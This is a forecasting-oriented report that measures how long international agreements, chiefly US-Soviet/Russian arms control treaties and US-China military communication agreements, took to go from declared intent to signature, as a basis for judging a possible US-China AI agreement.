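# How long international AI agreements take to move from declared intent to signed text

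## What counts as declared intent, and what counts as a signed text?

International agreements usually begin when two or more governments announce that they will negotiate on some subject. Their officials then meet, and weeks or decades later ministers or leaders sign a text, though sometimes nobody signs anything. How long an agreement took depends a good deal on which events one counts as the start and the end.

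Suppose that leaders announce cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI), and a forecaster has to estimate the chance that their governments sign a treaty by the end of the following year. Roughly this situation arose in September 2026. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI is the Trump administration's name for AI. Past agreements offer some guidance, but the forecaster must first decide which events mark the start and end of the period being measured.

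### Where the clock starts

The earliest event that could count as declared intent is a proposal by one side, such as a president's speech offering to ban a weapon. The date is easy to find, but the other government has not agreed to anything. A joint statement that talks will begin is a stronger candidate, because it publicly commits both governments to at least attend.

Each government also gives its delegation a negotiating mandate, a set of instructions on what to seek and what to refuse. Ronald Reagan signed one on 1 January 1985, directing Secretary of State George Shultz to establish "a sustained, formal negotiating process" with the Soviet Union on offensive nuclear arms, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. These mandates are usually internal, so outsiders cannot use them at the time as a starting date. When an international body launches a negotiation, however,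 the mandate is normally a public resolution, which can serve as the declared intent. The first session comes next. If the talks go well, an agreement in principle follows much later, when the governments announce that they have settled the main terms although the text is unfinished.

Counting from a late starting point makes every agreement look quick and, worse, leaves out the negotiations that never got that far. Governments announce an agreement in principle only when a negotiation is already going well, so times measured from that announcement are a poor basis for a forecast about two governments that have only promised to talk.

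This report mainly measures the time from joint declared intent to signature. Declared intent means a public statement by the governments concerned that they will negotiate an agreement on a named subject. It can be one joint document or two matching statements. The report also gives times measured between other points where these change the findings.

The rule is hard to apply in two cases. Governments sometimes negotiate in secret and announce only the result, which leaves no declaration of intent to put a date on. And some joint statements are so vague that it takes judgement to say whether they point to an agreement at all. The September 2026 summit produced a dialogue "to exchange views", which is not a promise to negotiate a text. But according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China's Foreign Ministry also said that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum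 on crisis communications between their militaries. That is a clear declaration of intent.

### Where the clock stops

The process has four possible end points. Most of the rules for them come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make treaties.

Initialling, in which negotiators put their initials on the text to fix its wording, is often the first step. It counts as signing only if the governments have agreed that it should. Adoption is the formal act that establishes the form and content of the text. It requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption and signature usually happen together in a negotiation between two countries, but months can pass between them after a large conference.

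Signature has one of two effects, depending on what the governments intended. A definitive signature binds the state at once, and the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that most routine bilateral treaties come into force this way. A signature subject to ratification does not bind the state until it later confirms its consent. In the meantime, unless the state makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Entry into force comes last, on the date the treaty sets or, if it sets none, once all the negotiating states have consented.

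Signature is the most useful of these end points because both binding and non-binding texts can be signed, and the date is easy to check. Measuring to entry into force would combine the time diplomats take with the time legislatures take. A signed text is a written document, legally binding or not, that representatives of the governments concerned have signed. An exchange of letters qualifies, although each side signs only its own letter. A joint statement that leaders release without signing does not qualify, however important it may be, and its release date belongs with the other measures of timing.

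### One treaty, eight clocks

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) shows how much the measured time can depend on which event counts as the start. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

| Start of the clock | Date | Time to signature |
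|---|---|---|
| NATO offers negotiations | December 1979 | about 8 years |
| **First joint statement that talks will begin** | **24 September 1981** | **6 years 2 months** |
| Reagan's "zero option" proposal | 18 November 1981 | 6 years 3 weeks |
| Agreed date of the first session | 30 November 1981 | 6 years 1 week |
| Second joint statement, after a breakdown | 8 January 1985 | 35 months |
| First session of the new talks | 12 March 1985 | 33 months |
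| First US draft of the treaty | 4 March 1987 | 9 months |
| Agreement in principle | 18 September 1987 | 81 days |

NATO, the Western military alliance, acted first, deciding to place 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and at the same time to seek negotiations on limiting such weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's history of the treaty dates this decision to 12 November 1979, which appears to be an error. *Nitze on INF Terminology*, from the Federation of American Scientists, dates the ministers' decision to mid-December, as most accounts do. The Soviet Union at first refused to talk, and preliminary discussions began only in autumn 1980.

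The first joint declared intent came a year later. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of a meeting on 23 September 1981, shows Secretary of State Alexander Haig and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spending much of it on the wording of one short statement. Haig wanted to mention verification, and Gromyko wanted to include "the principle of equality and equal security". They could not agree on terms for including either phrase, so they dropped both and arranged to release the rest at eight the next morning, Washington time. The remaining text was still fairly specific. It gave a subject, a place, an opening date of 30 November and the name of each side's chief negotiator, so anyone could check within ten weeks whether the governments had meant it.

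Reagan proposed the zero option on 18 November in a speech at the National Press Club. *The Zero Option Proposal to the Soviets* (Skidmore, 1987), a White House memo, identifies that speech as the proposal's origin. The United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union eliminated its own. Reagan later presented the treaty as the realisation of this offer, but the count should start earlier, because the two governments had announced their talks eight weeks before he made his one-sided proposal.

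The talks then collapsed. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, and there were no INF negotiations in 1984. On 8 January 1985 Shultz and Gromyko announced new ones, and a White House statement set the opening for 12 March (Reagan Library, 1985). It is debatable whether this was a new declared intent or a resumption of the old one. This report counts from the first joint statement, which gives six years and two months, and shows the restart beside it. A forecaster in September 1981 could not have known that a walkout was coming, and counting only from the restart would hide the risk of one.

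The 1985 statement is also hard to match to the treaty signed in 1987. It covered space, strategic and intermediate-range arms as a package, with all the questions "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". The Soviet Union did not announce that it was ready for a separate INF agreement until 28 February 1987, and the United States presented a draft text four days later. On a strict reading, the treaty covered only one part of what the governments had set out to negotiate in 1985.

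The agreement in principle is better dated to the statement of 18 September 1987 than to the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. In the September statement (Reagan Library, 1987), Shultz and the new Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced "agreement in principle to conclude a treaty" and told their delegations to resolve the remaining technical issues and finish the draft. At Reykjavik, fourteen months before the signing, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on a ceiling of 100 warheads for each side, but the final treaty set the number at zero, so the summit had not settled the main terms.

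The same statement also covered two other subjects that were much less advanced. On strategic arms, the ministers promised an intensive effort towards a treaty on 50% reductions. On nuclear testing, they agreed to begin negotiations before 1 December. A reader who assumed that all the subjects were equally advanced would have badly misjudged how close each text was to being signed.

Negotiators still had substantive work to do in the last 81 days. On 30 October, after the summit and signing had been announced, a reporter asked whether the treaty was finished, and Shultz answered, "It's not done" (Reagan Library, 1987). On 25 November, thirteen days before the ceremony, Reagan said that the ministers had cleared the remaining obstacles but that details were still open (Reagan Library, 1987).

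The INF Treaty came into force 176 days after it was signed, when the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification. The official dates in World History Commons' *INF Treaty* (1987) show that the Senate advised ratification on 27 May 1988 and that the exchange took place on 1 June.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

Forecasters can lose points by confusing the two meanings of "treaty". Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. The United Nations guide gives the example of the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration is a statement of aspirations. The difference is whether the governments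 intended to create legal rights and duties, which can be hard to establish, according to the guide.

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report, that a treaty in US domestic usage is a binding agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate have consented. An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president concludes it without that vote, sometimes with the backing of ordinary legislation. Most US international commitments are not treaties in this narrower sense. Many are non-binding instruments, or political commitments, which create no legal duty, although breaking them can have other harmful consequences.

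The Senate votes on a treaty after it is signed, so the vote doesn't directly add to the time between declared intent and signed text. It may affect that time indirectly, because an administration that doubts it can win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate has a reason to choose a different form of agreement from the start.

China's procedure also separates conclusion from ratification. Under the *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990, LexisNexis China), the State Council, which is the central government, concludes treaties and agreements with foreign states. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. More detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties*. They require officials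 to notify the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding any treaty that touches vital national interests. An AI agreement could well be such a treaty, in which case this step would fall within the period that the main clock measures.

Suppose the United States and China sign a two-page text on warning each other about AI incidents. If the text is a political commitment, a forecast question about a "treaty" should resolve no, meaning that the people running the question rule that the event did not happen. If it is an executive agreement, it is a treaty in the international sense but not the American one, so the resolution depends on the question's detailed rules. A question that a joint statement can satisfy, such as one on shared AI safety benchmarks at Mantic (2026), might resolve yes without any signature.

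The end point matters as much as the form. A question on whether Washington and Moscow would sign an INF treaty by 31 December 1987 would have resolved yes, but a question on whether they would be party to one by that date would have resolved no. Forecasters account for this difference. In late 2024, they gave 35% for 2030 on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which asked whether the United States and China would sign, and 20% for the same year on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*. Those figures are too old to use as forecasts, but if the two countries would almost always sign a treaty before becoming party to it, forecasters thought that a treaty signed by 2030 had only a little better than an even chance of binding both by then.

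### Counting cases that have not finished

Turning a list of past agreements into a probability requires four more terms. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, such as all arms control negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that set. If governments signed within three years in six of ten cases, the base rate for signature within three years is 60%. Choosing the reference class is harder than calculating the base rate. A US-China treaty on AI could belong with arms control between rivals, with US-China agreements on any subject, or with earlier agreements on AI, and these classes may give different base rates.

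An open case is a declared intent that has not yet produced a signed text. At the end of 1984, the INF negotiation was an open case, 39 months old, with no talks under way. It would have been wrong to record it as a failure or to record its duration as 39 months, because people knew only that a treaty would take longer than that, if one came at all. Statisticians call such a case right-censored.

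Leaving out agreements that are still unsigned makes diplomacy look faster than it is. Suppose governments declare their intent to reach five agreements. They sign three of them after 6, 12 and 18 months, and the other two are still unsigned after 36. The three signed agreements took 12 months on average, but governments signed only two of the five within that time, and the median for all five is 18 months.

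The hazard is the chance that a still unsigned agreement is signed in the next period. If 100 agreements are unsigned at the start of a month and governments sign five of them before it ends, the monthly hazard is 5%. To get from there to a deadline, one multiplies the chances of *not* signing. With a constant monthly hazard *h*, the chance of a signature within *n* months is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>

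so a hazard of 5% a month gives 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%, over a year. Simply adding up twelve fives would give 60%, which is too high, because an agreement can be signed only once.

In real negotiations, the chance of signing in a given month changes over time. The INF negotiation produced one signature in about 75 months, an average chance of a little over 1% a month. That figure is much too high for 1984, when the two sides were not meeting, and far too low for the autumn of 1987.

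## How long did US agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia take?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated over nuclear weapons for half a century while aiming them at each other. Their agreements give many examples of rivals signing texts about a dangerous technology, and most of the dates are easy to check. The table below covers ten of the agreements, from 1963 to 2010. Two of them, on the Hot Line and the nuclear risk reduction centres, only help the governments communicate, and the other eight limit weapons or tests. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. "Strategic" arms are the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country could strike the other's homeland.

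Verification is intrusive if one country's inspectors may work on the other's territory. "National means" are a country's own satellites and other sensors, which need no such access. The last column shows whether negotiators began with an earlier text they could adapt.

| Agreement | Declared intent | Signed | Days | Intrusive verification | Draft or model at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
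| Hot Line | 5 April 1963 | 20 June 1963 | 76 | No | No |
| Partial Test Ban | 31 October 1958 (restart 10 June 1963) | 5 August 1963 | 1,739 (56 from restart) | No | Not in 1958; Western proposals by 1963 |
| SALT I | 1 July 1968 | 26 May 1972 | 1,425 | No, national means | No |
| SALT II | 26 May 1972 (framework 24 November 1974) | 18 June 1979 | 2,579 (1,667 from framework) | No, national means | In part, SALT I |
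| INF treaty | 24 September 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 2,266 | Yes | No |
| START I | 31 May 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 3,348 | Yes | No |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres | 21 November 1985 | 15 September 1987 | 663 | No | No |
| START II | 17 June 1992 | 3 January 1993 | 200 | Yes | Yes, START I |
| Moscow Treaty | 13 November 2001 | 24 May 2002 | 192 | No | No |
| New START | 1 April 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 372 | Yes | Yes, START I |

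### Medians and ranges

| Group | Agreements | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2 years 10 months | 76 days to 9 years 2 months |
| Communication or notification | 2 | 1 year | 76 days to 1 year 10 months |
| Verified arms limits | 6 | 5 years | 200 days to 9 years 2 months |
| Verified arms limits with on-site inspection | 4 | 3 years 7 months | 200 days to 9 years 2 months |

The overall median of about 34 months is rough because it is the midpoint of a wide gap between the risk reduction centres, at 663 days, and SALT I, at 1,425 days. It also depends heavily on the start date chosen for the test ban. The INF treaty is timed from the first joint statement, not from the restart after the Soviet walkout, so consistency requires timing the test ban from the first talks in 1958. Timing it from June 1963 would cut the overall median to about 17 months. Timing SALT II from its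 1974 framework would leave the overall median unchanged but lower the median for verified limits to 4 years and 3 months.

Negotiators adapted START I to produce two of the four treaties with on-site inspection, START II in 200 days and New START in 372. The other two, the INF treaty and START I itself, had no such model and took 2,266 and 3,348 days. Four treaties are too few to prove much about whether a template saves time, but the gap is large enough to make the median of 3 years and 7 months a poor guide to any one case.

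All ten negotiations ended in a signature, so the medians are too short for a forecaster who doesn't yet know whether talks will succeed.

### The Partial Test Ban: 56 days, after almost five years

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, they proposed 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. They also accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to tell an explosion from an earthquake. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year and negotiate a ban. The Soviet Union accepted, and the two countries and Britain opened talks on 31 October. The table uses that date because all three governments had clearly committed themselves by then.

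The test ban talks stalled over inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States's standard request in the early 1960s was 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later treated eight to ten as sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. The Soviet Union usually offered three and at times none. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

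The negotiators had come close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. They agreed on a ban with an exception for small underground explosions, which a moratorium would cover, and left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for the leaders to decide at a summit in Paris. The chance of an agreement disappeared after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane on 1 May.

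A ban that left out underground tests would have avoided the problem, since each side could detect tests in the other environments from outside. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, but Moscow had just resumed testing and insisted on a comprehensive ban (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The three-power conference adjourned in January 1962 without a treaty. An eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva took up the subject two months later and also made no progress.

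After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments were keener to reach an agreement but kept arguing about the number of inspections until the following spring. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that talks would soon begin in Moscow, "looking toward early agreement on a comprehensive test ban treaty", according to the Office of the Historian. On 2 July Khrushchev said publicly that he would accept a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. When he met the American envoy, Averell Harriman, on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. According to the Office of the Historian, Harriman and his British colleague replied that they still preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept one for the three environments, without inspection.

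The Americans had another sign that a comprehensive ban was no longer possible. A member of the delegation told Kimball and Boese that the Americans had telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were experts on underground explosions, and nobody had answered. The negotiators finished the limited treaty in ten days and initialled it on 25 July. It was signed on 5 August.

Once Moscow had changed its mind, the governments took 56 days to turn a long-standing Western offer into a treaty. They managed it by leaving out underground testing, which had divided them since 1958 and which they continued for three decades. They had originally announced a comprehensive ban. States did not complete one until 1996, so a forecast question written in the words of Kennedy's speech would have stayed at "no" for 33 years.

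### SALT I and SALT II: limits without inspectors

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the start of the SALT I talks. President Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that the two governments had agreed to discuss limits on strategic weapons and on defences against them. Soviet troops invaded on 20 August, before anyone had announced a date or place for the talks. The first session opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, under a new US president, about a third of the way through the 1,425 days between Johnson's announcement and the signing.

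The delegations next disagreed about what to count. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Soviet side wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other's territory, which would have covered American bombers in Europe but not the Soviet missiles pointed at Western Europe. The Soviet side later tried to limit the talks to missile defences. On 20 May 1971 the governments announced that they would compromise on a permanent treaty on defences, together with some limits on offensive weapons. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive arms a year later. Neither agreement let inspectors enter the other side's territory.

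The interim agreement also declared the intent for SALT II in Article VII, which committed both governments to continue active negotiations on strategic offensive arms. The new talks opened in November 1972. The Vladivostok summit two years later, from which many accounts measure SALT II, produced an agreement in principle. President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, of which no more than 1,320 could be systems with multiple warheads. The Atomic Archive's text of the *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) shows that the two leaders expected their delegations to resume work in January 1975.

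Those delegations then needed four years and seven months. The two governments had agreed on ceilings at Vladivostok but had not settled which weapons fell under them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they could not agree on how to treat cruise missiles or on whether the ceiling covered a new Soviet bomber, which the Americans called Backfire. The Carter administration proposed deeper cuts in March 1977, and the Soviet Union rejected them as inconsistent with Vladivostok. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 18 June 1979. The INF treaty followed its agreement in principle by only 81 days, so such announcements can come near the end of a negotiation or before it is half over.

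### START I: nine years for a verified reduction

Ronald Reagan wrote to Brezhnev on 7 May 1982 and two days later, in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois, called for talks on reducing strategic arms. The 31 May statement in the Reagan Library (1982) said that both countries had agreed to begin formal negotiations in Geneva on 29 June, and named the two chief negotiators. The White House and the Kremlin both announced the talks, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S., Russia to open N-talks*.

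The START I negotiations are better dated from 1982, but they could also be counted from 1979, which would make them twelve years long. When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979, they also agreed on guidelines for further talks, including "significant and substantial reductions". Those talks never opened, and Reagan's administration designed its own.

At the first session the United States proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads to 5,000 on each side, with no more than 2,500 on land-based intercontinental missiles. Five rounds brought little progress, and in December 1983, after NATO began deploying its new missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union refused to set a date for resuming. The talks restarted on 12 March 1985 as part of the package that also covered intermediate-range missiles and space weapons. By then Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme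 to develop defences against ballistic missiles, and the Soviet Union insisted on limits to SDI before it would change its position on strategic arms.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to limit each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*. Each government presented a draft treaty in 1987, and at the Washington summit that December the two sides added a limit of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles. All three figures are in the treaty that Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991. More than half of the nine years therefore came after the two sides had agreed on the two main limits.

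Three matters took up much of the remaining time.

- **Missile defence.** The Soviet Union demanded limits on SDI at Reykjavik, and Reagan refused. Moscow kept the link between the two subjects until September 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze dropped it at a meeting in Wyoming, while reserving the right to withdraw from START if the United States broke the ABM Treaty.
- **Mobile missiles.** The American draft of May 1987 banned them, partly because they are hard to count. The United States withdrew the ban at the Wyoming meeting, on condition that Congress paid for American mobile missiles, and the Soviet Union accepted American proposals on the elements of verification.
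- **Counting rules.** A bomber can carry many cruise missiles or none. In May 1990 the ministers agreed that each of the first 150 American heavy bombers could carry up to 20 but would count as carrying 10, with a separate rule for Soviet bombers. They moved sea-launched cruise missiles into a separate political commitment with a limit of 880.

The change of president also delayed the talks by several months. Reagan had hoped to finish before he left office in January 1989 but did not. Bush ordered a review of arms control policy, and the talks resumed only on 21 June. The State Department's *Preface* to its documents on the final years describes how in 1991, after the Gulf War and with the Soviet economy declining sharply, Bush told his team to "sprint" towards an agreement in time for a summer summit. The delegations held their last plenary in Geneva on 29 July, which lasted 52 minutes,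 according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991). The presidents signed in Moscow two days later.

START I was the first treaty to require both countries to reduce their strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* (2022). Its negotiators had to devise much of what later negotiators could copy, including rules for inspecting strategic forces. They could build on the INF treaty, whose verification provisions Reagan and Gorbachev adopted as a starting point in December 1987. START I took another three years and four months to enter into force after it was signed, because the Soviet Union broke up and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which also had strategic weapons on their territory, had to join.

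### START II and the Moscow Treaty: two short clocks

Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II 200 days after their joint understanding of 17 June 1992. That understanding was both a declared intent and an agreement in principle, since it already contained the main reductions and a ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Bush had suggested to Gorbachev in March 1990 that follow-on talks should eliminate such missiles, and at the Washington summit that year the two leaders promised to begin those talks "at the earliest practical date". Counting from that summit would give about two years and seven months. The table counts from 1992 because the Soviet government, which made the earlier promise, had ceased to exist. Since the subject was not new in 1992, the 200 days do not show how long two governments need to settle a new one.

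The Moscow Treaty has the weakest starting date of the ten. On 13 November 2001, George W. Bush announced that he would cut American strategic warheads, and Vladimir Putin said that Russia would respond in kind. Putin wanted a treaty, while Bush was willing to put the cuts in writing but saw no need for a long negotiation. They signed a very short text on 24 May 2002. It had no inspection system of its own, but START I was still in force and let each country inspect the other's forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* calls the Moscow Treaty "far less formal" than what Russia later wanted in place of START I.

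### New START: 372 days with a model to copy

The declaration of intent that Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev issued on 1 April 2009 is probably the clearest in the table. The White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States of America and Russia Regarding Negotiations* (2009) promised a "comprehensive, legally binding agreement" to replace START I. It named the agreement's subject, required lower limits than the Moscow Treaty's and called for verification based on experience with START I. Negotiators were to report by July, and the governments intended to conclude the agreement before START I expired in December.

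Some of the preparation took place under the Bush administration. Russia wanted a new treaty that kept many of START I's definitions and counting rules. The administration at first preferred to extend some monitoring informally, then accepted the idea of a treaty in 2008, though a looser one than Russia wanted. That December the two sides agreed that they wanted to replace START I before it expired, and left the work to Obama's team.

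START I expired on 5 December 2009, 248 days after the joint statement, with no treaty to replace it. The presidents had kept saying publicly until shortly before then that they would finish in time, according to *A new START to begin with* (2010). On 4 December they issued another joint statement, promising to keep working "in the spirit of" the old treaty (White House, *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America*, 2009). They signed the new treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, 124 days late, so the negotiation took 50% longer than planned.

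The United States and Russia missed the deadline even though both would lose the right to inspect when START I expired. A page by Senate Democrats, who were pressing for ratification of New START, complained that American inspectors had not visited any Russian nuclear facility since the expiry.

The Arms Control Association's *New START to Be Signed April 8* describes a year of "missed deadlines" in which the presidents reportedly met or spoke by telephone 14 times. The main text, about 20 pages long, had been essentially ready for months. One of the harder disputes concerned telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. START I had largely banned encrypting it. American officials had assumed Russia would accept an updated version of the old verification system, but Russian negotiators argued that the ban had made sense only because START I restricted new missile types, which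 the new treaty would not. As a compromise, the two sides agreed to exchange data on up to five tests a year. They also argued about missile defence, as they had in the 1980s.

Using START I as a model saved the negotiators a great deal of work, but each government still had to decide which parts of it to keep. New START also limited deployed warheads directly, to 1,550, and let inspectors check the number on individual missiles, whereas START I had assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and counted the missiles. Obama announced the finished treaty on 26 March, and the signing followed 13 days later.

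### Communication and notification agreements

The Hot Line agreement is the fastest in the table. The United States proposed a direct link between the two capitals in a working paper of 12 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union announced its acceptance on 5 April 1963 (Stanley Center, 2020). The chief delegates opened direct talks on 9 April, according to an Associated Press report in the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. The report warned against expecting quick results because the two sides needed telecommunications experts and had to decide whether to let Britain take part. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement ten weeks later, without Britain.

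The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is short, and its main promise is to establish the link "as soon as technically feasible". An annex contains most of the detail. The cable was to run through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each country would supply the other with four sets of teleprinters and a year's spare parts. The agreement didn't limit weapons, and either government would notice at once if the line stopped working, so they didn't have to negotiate inspections.

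The agreement on nuclear risk reduction centres took much longer, at 22 months. These are offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange notifications, for example about missile launches. The starting date of November 1985 is arguably too early, because Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Geneva only that experts would study the idea. Formal negotiations came later.

Two agreements are a small sample, so this section adds two more with known dates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* reports that Reagan proposed adding a fax connection to the Hot Line in May 1983, that talks opened that August, and that the governments signed on 17 July 1984, about 11 months after talks opened. The second addition is an agreement on a joint centre for sharing missile warnings. The Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint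 Center* (2000) gives its date as 4 June 2000, 641 days after the joint statement of 2 September 1998 that it refers to as its guide. Including these two raises the median for communication agreements from one year to about 16 months and leaves the range unchanged. The median for the whole set falls from 34 months to about 21.

None of the four agreements took as long as two years, and the governments often signed such texts while larger negotiations were stuck. A working group under the SALT delegations produced an agreement to move the Hot Line to satellites, which the governments signed in September 1971, eight months before SALT I. During the long negotiation of START I, they signed agreements on risk reduction centres in 1987, on notifying each other of missile launches in 1988, and on giving notice of major bomber exercises in 1989. The governments could evidently agree on communication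 while disagreeing about weapons for years, so none of these signatures was a sign that START I was about to follow.

### If the clock starts at the first proposal

The next table gives the earliest dates that can reasonably count as official proposals for seven of the ten agreements. For New START, it uses the two governments' shared wish of December 2008, because it is hard to say which of them proposed a replacement first.

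| Agreement | First proposal | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|
| Hot Line | US draft disarmament treaty, 18 April 1962 | 1 year 2 months |
| Partial Test Ban | Soviet disarmament plan, 10 May 1955 | 8 years 3 months |
| SALT I | US proposal for a verified freeze, January 1964 | 8 years 4 months |
| INF treaty | NATO offer, December 1979 | 8 years |
| START I | Reagan's letter to Brezhnev, 7 May 1982 | 9 years 3 months |
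| START II | Bush's proposal to Gorbachev, 20 March 1990 | 2 years 9 months |
| New START | Shared wish to replace START I, December 2008 | 1 year 4 months |

If SALT II, the risk reduction centres and the Moscow Treaty keep their original starting dates, the median for all ten agreements rises from 2 years and 10 months to just under 5 years. For verified arms limits, it rises from 5 years to about 7 and a half years. Both higher medians could be underestimates, since an earlier proposal could be found for any of the three.

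The starting date makes the most difference for the test ban, which took eight weeks from Kennedy's speech but more than eight years from the first Soviet proposal, in 1955. Kimball and Boese doubt that the 1955 proposal was serious. It was part of a plan to close all foreign military bases, which Washington was bound to refuse, and they regard the proposals of those years as mainly propaganda. The United States raised a limited ban, close to the one eventually signed, in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The starting date for START I is also hard to choose, because Carter's offer of March 1977 already contained significant reductions. Counted from that offer, the negotiation would have taken more than 14 years.

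First proposals are a poor starting point for most forecasts. Governments make many offers that they expect the other side to reject, and nobody keeps a complete list of the ones that produced no agreement. Looking back from a signed treaty to the first mention of its subject also tends to make the process look more continuous than it was.

Communication agreements were still fairly quick when measured from the first proposal. The Hot Line took 14 months from its first appearance in a disarmament draft, and 190 days from the working paper that presented it as a measure the governments could adopt on its own. The fax connection also took 14 months from Reagan's proposal. In June 1989 George H. W. Bush proposed that the two countries notify each other of strategic exercises, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement to do so that September.

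## How long have US-China agreements taken?

The United States and China have signed far fewer security agreements than Washington and Moscow, and most of them only help the two militaries communicate. The table below uses the same measure, the time from declared intent to signed text, for six signed agreements and a seventh promised in September 2026. None of the six gives either country a right to inspect the other's forces, so the last column describes what each agreement does instead.

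| Agreement | Declared intent | Signed | Days | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cooperation | 1981 | 23 July 1985 | about 4 years | Terms for civilian nuclear trade |
| Maritime consultation | 29 October 1997 | 19 January 1998 | 82 | Meetings on safety at sea |
| Leaders' hotline | 29 October 1997 | late April 1998 | about 180 | A direct line between the presidents |
| Defence telephone link | 2 June 2007 | 29 February 2008 | 272 | A direct line between the defence ministries |
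| Two military memoranda | August 2013 | November 2014 | about 450 | Voluntary notifications and rules for encounters |
| Phase One trade deal | 1 December 2018 | 15 January 2020 | 410 | Purchases, tariffs and market access |
| Crisis communications memorandum | 26 September 2026 | No reported signing by 5 December 2026 | open, 70 so far | Communication between the militaries in a crisis |

The six signed US-China agreements took a median of about 11 months, compared with 34 months for the ten between Washington and Moscow. This gap doesn't mean that Washington and Beijing negotiate faster, because eight of the ten agreements with Moscow limited weapons or tests and none of the six with Beijing does. The four US-China military agreements took a median of just over seven months, while the US-Soviet and US-Russian agreements on communication took a median of 12 or 16 months, depending on how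 many are included.

### Two agreements from the 1997 summit

President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin met in Washington on 29 October 1997. Their joint statement, published by The White House (1997), included a promise to set up a direct communications link between the two presidents. On naval safety, the two countries had already "reached agreement on the establishment of a consultation mechanism", according to the summit text reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The measured time for the maritime agreement therefore starts at an agreement in principle, after officials had presumably negotiated some of it in private.

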